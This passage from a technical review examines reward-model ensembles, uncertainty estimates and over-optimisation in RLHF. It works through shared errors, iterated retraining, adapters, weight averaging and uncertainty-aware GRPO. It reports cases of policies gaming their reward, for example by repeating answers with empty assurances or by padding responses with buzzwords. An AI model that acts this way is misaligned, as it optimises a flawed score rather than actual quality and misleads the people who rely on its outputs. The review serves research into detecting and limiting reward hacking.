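expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

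where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for a response. Averaging shrinks only the second part of the error, and disagreement measures only that part. The table shows three ensembles of five members, each with a total error variance of 1 per member.

| Shared part | Own part | Disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
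| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The ensemble whose members agree most has the least accurate average. Low disagreement could therefore mean that all five reward models are accurate or that they all make the same mistake.

The scores alone cannot show whether the members share an error or are all right. Suppose every member gives lists 2 points more than they deserve. The scores would be the same if lists really were worth 2 points more and the members were right, so any rule that uses only the scores must give the same answer in both cases. The rules discussed here all pass on the full 2 points, because adding 2 to every member's score raises the mean, median and minimum by 2 and leaves the standard deviation and variance unchanged.

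Cautious rules can reduce a shared error if its size differs between members. Suppose the five members overrate a list by 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 points. The mean then overrates it by 2 points, UWO with λ = 0.5 by 1.4 and the minimum by 1. If the policy exaggerates the feature k times as much, and the errors grow in proportion, the minimum overrates the response by k points, which grows without limit. UWO overrates it by 2k − 0.6k² points, which stops rising at about k = 1.7. So UWO can halt this kind of exploitation, provided the members' errors differ enough.

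Ensembles may not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. In the earlier example, the five members each added between 0.9 and 1.1 points for every 100 extra words. With λ = 0.5, the UWO score would keep rising with length until the answer was about 25,000 words too long.

Shared errors also limit how much a larger ensemble can help. If 60% of each member's error variance is shared, the variance of the mean's error falls from 1 with one member to 0.73 with three, 0.70 with four and 0.68 with five, and it cannot fall below 0.6 however many members are added. This may partly explain why Coste and colleagues gained so little from a fifth member. It does not explain the visible gap between three and four members, which may have depended on which reward model they happened to add.

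Afrin and Shihab also work out how far searching for high scores can exploit the errors that remain. If someone draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest combined score, that score overstates the response's quality by at most

√(2v · ln K)

on average, apart from any offset common to all responses to the prompt. Here v is the variance of the error in the combined score, and the formula assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. With K = 12,500, the limit is 4.3 for a single reward model with v = 1 and 3.6 for the five members with v = 0.68. A single model reaches 3.6 at a K of only about 600. Under these assumptions an ensemble allows a much longer search before the same harm becomes possible, but the limit keeps rising with K. The result covers sampling from a fixed policy. When PPO changes the policy, v can grow as well.

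In a small test with known answers, the rule for combining the judges' scores made almost no difference. A weak language model wrote 32 solutions to each of a set of school maths problems, and five learned judges scored them. On 120 test problems, the solution with the highest mean score was correct 10.0% of the time. Selecting by the minimum score or with an uncertainty penalty gave one more correct answer in each case (10.8%). Using five judges raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points over the average for a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Only about four in ten problems had a correct solution among the 32, so the test could not have detected small differences between rules.

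Disagreement can still be useful on unusual responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared the disagreement between two 8-billion-parameter reward models with the score from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. On the starting policy's responses, the correlation was only −0.05, so penalising disagreement there would mostly add noise to the reward. The correlation was −0.70 on responses from a policy that had learned to get a high score from one reward model and a low score from the other.

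The second figure probably overstates how well disagreement would protect an ordinary policy. The measure appears to subtract a multiple of the second model's score from the first model's, so it also rises whenever the second model gives a low score. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the second model's accuracy. Training on an ensemble with a disagreement penalty would also push the policy away from responses on which the models disagree and towards ones that both overrate.

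Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, give an example of shared errors where answers were easy to check. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, basing the reward on a language model's probability of answering yes when asked whether each solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its answer and to add empty assurances that no other conclusion was possible.

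Four evaluators from different model families gave a smoother reward but ended in the same collapse, because the policy found forms of reasoning that most of them scored highly. These evaluators were general language models answering a question, not reward models fitted to comparisons, but they differed from one another far more than five copies with different random seeds. The combination rule was also already fairly cautious. It averaged the logarithms of the four probabilities, so three evaluators giving 99% and one giving 1% produced the same reward as all four giving 31%.

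Outside information worked better. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single evaluator and showed it the correct answer on only 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined slightly instead of collapsing. This is expected if evaluators share errors, since a known answer can expose a mistake that every evaluator makes.

### When the reward model learns from new comparisons

Most tasks have no answers to look up, so the usual source of outside information is a fresh set of comparisons. Coste and colleagues froze their reward models and left open whether ensembles would also help if developers kept retraining the reward models on the policy's latest responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this repeated retraining with the same 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million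 parameters. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

The ensemble contained one reward model from each round, so its members were trained on different responses. With the smaller reward models, optimising the mean of all the models so far was no better than using the latest one alone. One likely reason is that by the fourth round, three of the four members had not been trained on responses from the most recent policy, but they carried three-quarters of the weight in the mean.

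Training a single reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds worked best. That model learned from all 4,000 comparisons, while each of the ensemble's four members learned from only 1,000 of them. It also needed less compute during policy training, since an ensemble has to score every response several times.

The ensembles did better with the larger reward models. Taking the mean or the lowest score improved more than the other options did, and by the fourth round both came close to the result from pooling the data. Wolf and colleagues take this as a sign that combining reward models needs models with enough capacity. They tested only two sizes, both very small, so it is hard to know whether the trend continues. They also took the lowest of the raw scores, so a difference in offset between the models from two rounds could have affected which one supplied it.

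New comparisons reduced over-optimisation with or without an ensemble. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained in every version.

A better reward model could not always repair a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued training from the previous round's policy, the average gold score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. Restarting each round from the original model was more reliable, but it discarded anything useful the policy had learned in earlier rounds.

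These experiments only partly answer Coste and colleagues' question. Wolf and colleagues did not train several reward models with different seeds on the pooled comparisons, which would be the most natural way to combine an ensemble with fresh labels. Every member would then be trained on the new data, and the members could still differ on cases the data do not cover.

### What larger models and human judges would add

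The largest reward models in these three comparisons of trained policies had 3 billion parameters. Size seems to help, since larger reward models are harder to exploit and ensembles of them kept an advantage over a single model. But larger models trained on similar text could share more of their errors. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four learned judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. They used another learned judge as the reference, and this method can't distinguish that judge's random errors from errors the whole panel shares, so the true number could be higher.

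The same problem affects any experiment in which one model judges another. If the judge's errors are independent of the ensemble's, they make the ensemble look worse than it is. If the judge shares the ensemble's errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues' first judge seems to have done, the shared errors hide reward hacking. Using two judges helps only if both judges track quality and their errors are unrelated. On open-ended prompts, Afrin and Shihab found that two judges from different model families tended weakly to rank responses in opposite orders (correlation −0.21).

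Human judgements would avoid much of this difficulty, but none of these studies had people evaluate the trained policies. A limited literature search found no experiment in which people compared a language-model policy trained on a reward-model ensemble with one trained on a single member. Even a small test could help show whether the advantage measured with automatic judges also appears in human judgements. Fu and colleagues judged 200 responses by hand when they evaluated their bounded reward, and a similar check could be run on ensemble-trained policies at several distances from the starting model.

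## Can one model do the work of several?

The ensembles in those experiments consist of complete reward models, so each added member increases training time, memory use and scoring time. To reduce this overhead, researchers have looked for ways to get the accuracy of an average, or the warning provided by disagreement between members, from a single network.

### What five reward models cost

Training five reward models takes five times as long as training one, but needs no extra memory if developers train them one after another. Policy training does need more memory, because all five must be loaded to score responses. Suppose the policy and the reward models have 7 billion parameters each. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen model takes 14 GB. A model in training takes about 112 GB, because the optimiser also stores gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the weights. PPO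 trains two models, the policy and a value network, and keeps two frozen, the starting model and a reward model, for a total of about 252 GB. Four more reward models add 56 GB, or 22%. GRPO has no value network, so the same 56 GB adds 40%.

Scoring a response takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a training step takes about six. If PPO makes a single pass over each batch, it therefore needs roughly 20 operations per parameter per token with one reward model and 28 with five, an increase of 40%. Best-of-n sampling only generates and scores responses, so going from one reward model to five raises its total from 4 to 12.

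In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) call full ensembles infeasible for sufficiently large models. By this rough count, an ensemble adds a noticeable but moderate load to policy training. The load becomes a serious obstacle when the hardware is already full or the reward model is much larger than the policy. Four extra reward models of 70 billion parameters would need 560 GB of memory.

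### Several heads on one network

A language reward model consists of a large network and a small final layer. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of several thousand numbers, called an embedding. The final layer, or head, computes the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble in which k heads share one network. If the network has M parameters and each head has L, the ensemble needs M + kL parameters, whereas k separate models would need k(M + L). The network also runs only once per response instead of k times.

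Ahmed and colleagues tested this design with PPO, using policy and reward models with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 6.7 billion. In the training data, 25% of the preference labels were wrong. They compared a single reward model, an ensemble of three full reward models, and one network with three heads, and averaged the results over three random seeds. For the ensembles, they used the lowest score as the reward. With the single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three-headed model did better and reached a gold score similar to the full ensemble's.

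The three-headed model needed one pass through the comparisons, while each of the three full models needed three passes, or nine in total. Ahmed and colleagues report no measured times or memory use. They found that the full ensemble did not prevent over-optimisation when its members trained for only one pass, so the comparison depends on how long each version trains. Coste and colleagues had found that four members did noticeably better than three, but Ahmed and colleagues used three because they understood that study to have found no gain from more. A larger full ensemble might therefore have beaten the three-headed model.

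Heads on the same network can disagree because they start with different random weights. If two heads have weights w₁ and w₂, their scores for a response with embedding z differ by (w₁ − w₂)·z. Each training step moves a head's weights only along the difference between the embeddings of two compared responses. The heads keep their starting weights along directions that no comparison covers, so they disagree about responses that are unusual in those directions. But they all use the same embeddings, so if the network gives a true answer and an invented one the same embedding, each head scores the two equally.

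### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ inside the network without storing a full copy of it for each one. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two thin, trainable matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the LoRA rank is 16, A and B together have about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. Each ensemble member has its own set of these additions, called an adapter, and its own head.

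An adapter changes the calculation from the early layers onwards, so the network has to run once for every member. Adapters therefore save a lot of memory but little scoring time.

Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune the shared network on part of the preference data and then train the adapters. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, try to keep the members from being too similar by training the adapters to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix that combines them. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is larger when the adapters point in different directions. For two vectors of length 1, it is 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. However, adapters with different weights can still make the same errors.

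Zhai and colleagues also separate the effects of the uncertainty penalty and the KL penalty on the policy, so developers can make the policy avoid uncertain responses without holding it closer to its starting model.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

Another way to get several scores from one model is to leave dropout on while scoring. Developers run the model several times, with different units dropped at random, and treat the spread of the scores as uncertainty. If dropout is applied only right before the last layer, the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, need to run only once.

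The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate. Suppose a reward is the sum of terms wⱼzⱼ, and dropout removes each term with probability q and scales up the others to compensate. The variance of the score is then

[q / (1 − q)] · Σ (wⱼzⱼ)².

This formula does not include the number of comparisons. More data can change the weights, but the spread need not shrink towards zero the way epistemic uncertainty should.

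A Bayesian linear head does take the amount of data into account. Before training, it treats each weight of the head as a random number with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. After training, it approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights by a normal distribution around the best fit. This gives every response an uncertainty of

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and I is the identity matrix. The weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability for that comparison, so comparisons with p near 0.5 count most.

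For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, λ = 1, and 99 comparisons each involve responses that differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. If w is 1, H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A response with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. If a policy makes the second number ten times larger, the uncertainty rises to 10.

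*RewardUQ* also sets w to 1, because recomputing it after every new label would be slow. The true value is at most 0.25, so this gives each comparison at least four times its proper weight. Where data are plentiful, the estimated uncertainty is therefore at most half what it should be.

The arbitrary offset between prompts also affects uncertainty estimates. Suppose the second number in the embedding describes only the prompt, and two responses to it have embeddings (1, 5) and (0, 5). Each response has an uncertainty of about 5, because no comparison provides information about the second number, but the uncertainty of the difference between their rewards is only 0.1. *RewardUQ* computes an uncertainty for each response separately, which can make a comparison look uncertain even when the difference in reward is well known. Subtracting a reference response's embedding before computing u would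 avoid this.

The extra calculation is small. Hahami and colleagues put it at one run of the network plus one multiplication of a d × d matrix by a vector, where d is the length of the embedding. With d = 4,096, the multiplication takes about 34 million operations, compared with 14 billion to process a single token in a 7-billion-parameter network. However, the formula covers only uncertainty about the head and assumes the embedding is correct.

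### Predicting the spread directly

A reward model can also output a mean and a variance for each response, or several quantiles. A quantile is a value that the reward should fall below a given share of the time. Hahami and colleagues describe a method by Dorka that learns quantiles and trains the policy on the lower ones, so a response that might score very badly receives a lower reward.

The variance that a single reward model predicts differs from disagreement between ensemble members. *RewardUQ* classes predicted variance as noise in the data, not as epistemic uncertainty. Comparisons also give little information about this noise. If people prefer one response 60% of the time, the average reward gap could be 0.4 with no added noise, or 1 with random variation that has a standard deviation of about 3.6.

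The table compares the costs for a 7-billion-parameter network with embeddings of 4,096 numbers. The adapters have rank 16 and modify 128 square matrices.

| Method | Extra parameters or stored numbers | Runs of the network per response | Where members or samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full models | 28 billion | 5 | Everywhere |
| Five adapters | 84 million | 5 | Small changes in many layers |
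| Five linear heads | About 16,000 | 1 | Last layer |
| Dropout before the last layer | None | 1 | Which embedding numbers are missing |
| Bayesian linear head | 17 million | 1 | Last layer |
| Quantile outputs | A few thousand per quantile | 1 | No separate members |

### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models and then average their weights, parameter by parameter. The resulting single model needs no more storage or compute to run than any one of the originals, but training still takes as much compute as it does for a full ensemble.

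Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that performs badly, because the two can use different units for the same ability. In one network, unit 1 may respond to length and unit 2 to politeness, while in the other the roles are reversed. After averaging, both units respond to a blend of length and politeness. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model mostly keep their units' roles. *WARM* relies on the observation that their weights remain "linearly mode connected", meaning that the networks along the straight line between them also perform well.

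When the fine-tuned models have similar weights, averaging those weights gives nearly the same scores as averaging the models' predictions. The scores would be identical if the reward were an exactly linear function of the weights. Weight averaging should therefore keep most of the benefit of averaging predictions, but it should also keep any fault that all the members share. It also rules out members with different pretraining seeds, which made the most robust ensembles in some of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

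Ramé and colleagues report that, on summarisation, a policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. They also found improvements with best-of-n sampling. Because the 79.4% result comes from a comparison with a single reward model, it cannot show whether averaging weights is better than averaging scores.

A weight-averaged model gives each response one score and no measure of disagreement. Developers cannot use it to choose uncertain comparisons or penalise uncertain responses unless they also keep and run the original models. Hahami and colleagues describe this as trading information about the reward's distribution for robustness.

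At least one major developer has used weight averaging. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, lists weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback among the sources of reward used in training. The others include code execution results and known answers to maths problems. The released models were trained with all of these rewards, so their benchmark scores don't show the effect of weight averaging alone.

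### Which uncertainty estimates are best?

*RewardUQ* compares four methods that do estimate uncertainty.

| Method | Set-up | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads on a fixed network | 20 heads with two layers each | 32 billion parameters |
| Adapters | 8 adapters of rank 16 | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random patterns, on a policy trained directly on comparisons | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | One head on a fixed network | 32 billion |

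The adapters and dropout needed too much computation for the larger models. For dropout, the reward is based on how much more likely a response is under the trained model than under the starting model.

The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They then trained on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback (62,000 comparisons with AI-generated labels), Skywork (77,000) or the Tulu 3 collection (273,000). They tuned each method on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

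To judge the uncertainty, they count a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals (reward plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty) do not overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of confident right and confident wrong ones. The ranking score is

CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT), with α = 0.2.

With α = 0, the score would be the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of incorrect predictions that are confident. This score ignores accuracy, so the researchers chose a small positive α as a compromise. The next table shows the effect for reward models that get 800 of 1,000 comparisons right.

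| Reward model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 400 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Always confident | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Never confident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0.2, the always-confident model scores higher than one whose confidence is informative, even though it gives no useful warning. The researchers reduce this risk by discarding poorly calibrated settings before ranking the rest, but a higher ranking score still does not always mean better uncertainty estimates.

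No method scored highest in every setting. The Bayesian head did in most, but it did worse than the small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size affected the results most. Both methods that leave the network fixed improved a lot when they started from a Skywork model. When they started from plain Qwen3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the network to suit the task. Much of the earlier work used general language models, and the researchers think most of it would have benefited from a starting model already tuned for scoring responses.

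Part of this advantage comes from more data. The Skywork models had already learned from over 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains. The practical advice still holds, since anyone can download such a model, but the advantage is weak evidence about which method estimates uncertainty best.

Increasing model size brought diminishing gains. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, because confident mistakes fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. Their calibration plots complicate this explanation, because the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 models were slightly overconfident compared with the 4-billion-parameter ones on the few predictions they made with certainty. The small heads also became badly calibrated on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

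*RewardUQ* did not include an ensemble of full reward models, so it cannot show how much worse the methods that need less compute perform than a full ensemble. Its researchers also trained no policies, so that they could separate the quality of the estimates from the instability of reinforcement learning. Like Gleave and Irving's fixed set of summaries, RewardBench contains no responses that a policy has learned to write in order to exploit a particular reward model.

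### Using uncertainty inside GRPO

Ordinary GRPO treats all the scores in a group as equally reliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose giving doubtful scores less influence. Their reward model predicts quantiles, and the median is the reward.

The model learns each quantile with the pinball loss, which penalises underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90% quantile, predicting 1 point too low gives a loss of 0.9, and predicting 1 point too high gives a loss of 0.1. The average loss is smallest when 90% of the ratings fall below the prediction. The method requires a numerical rating for every response, such as a helpfulness score, so as tested it does not learn from comparisons. Its intervals reflect both disagreement among raters and missing data.

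Pan and colleagues then adjust the intervals using a fifth of the training data, which they hold back:

1. The quantiles divide the range of possible ratings into sections of equal probability. For each held-back response, the algorithm counts how many neighbouring sections it needs to include the actual rating, always taking the narrowest block.
2. It picks the number of sections that covers 90% of the held-back ratings.
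3. For a new response, the width of the narrowest block with that many sections measures the uncertainty.

This procedure, a form of conformal prediction, guarantees at least 90% coverage on average if the new responses come from the same distribution as the held-back ones. Policy training changes that distribution, so the guarantee is weakest where over-optimisation occurs. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this change may make the intervals unreliable.

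During GRPO, the algorithm converts each width into a noise variance nᵢ. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores, which leaves an estimate v of the real variation in quality, with a small positive minimum. The advantage is then

Aᵢ = [v / (v + nᵢ)] · (rᵢ − m) / √v,

where m is the group mean. As printed, the conversion divides the full width of the interval by 1.645. For normally distributed ratings, half the width would be correct, so the formula makes the noise variance four times too large.

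Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long answer full of buzzwords and bold type scores 20. The mean is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one 1.66. Suppose the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 10 for the long answer and 1 for the other three. The method then reduces the long answer's advantage to 0.40. But the good answer's advantage also falls, to −0.22, because the method still uses the ordinary mean, which the noisy score of 20 has pulled up. Giving noisy scores less weight in the mean too would fix this.

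The method should help more in groups whose scores hardly differ, such as the earlier example of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, its variance is 0.25, far larger than the group's 0.0125. The estimate v then drops to its minimum, and the advantages almost vanish.

Pan and colleagues compared their reward model with more than a dozen alternatives, all starting from the same existing reward model. For each method, they took the half of the test responses with the most certain predictions and calculated R², the share of the variation in the ratings of those responses that the predictions explain.

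| Method | HelpSteer, R² | HelpSteer, squared error | UltraFeedback, R² | UltraFeedback, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0.563 | 1.481 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.437 | 0.607 | 0.949 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.433 | 0.632 | 0.473 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.387 | 0.794 | 0.383 |

Their model came first on both datasets and on a third, which rates how harmful a response is. Its advantage over the deep ensemble looks larger in R² than in squared error, where it is 11% on HelpSteer and 19% on UltraFeedback. One reason is that R² also rises when the selected responses vary more in quality, and each method selected its own half of the responses. The test also does not separate accuracy in predicting ratings from skill at identifying which predictions to trust.

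Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but all their reported experiments measure predictions on fixed datasets. They leave wider tests of policy training to future work. Training policies with and without the new weighting, on the same reward model and at the same KL divergence, would show whether it helps.
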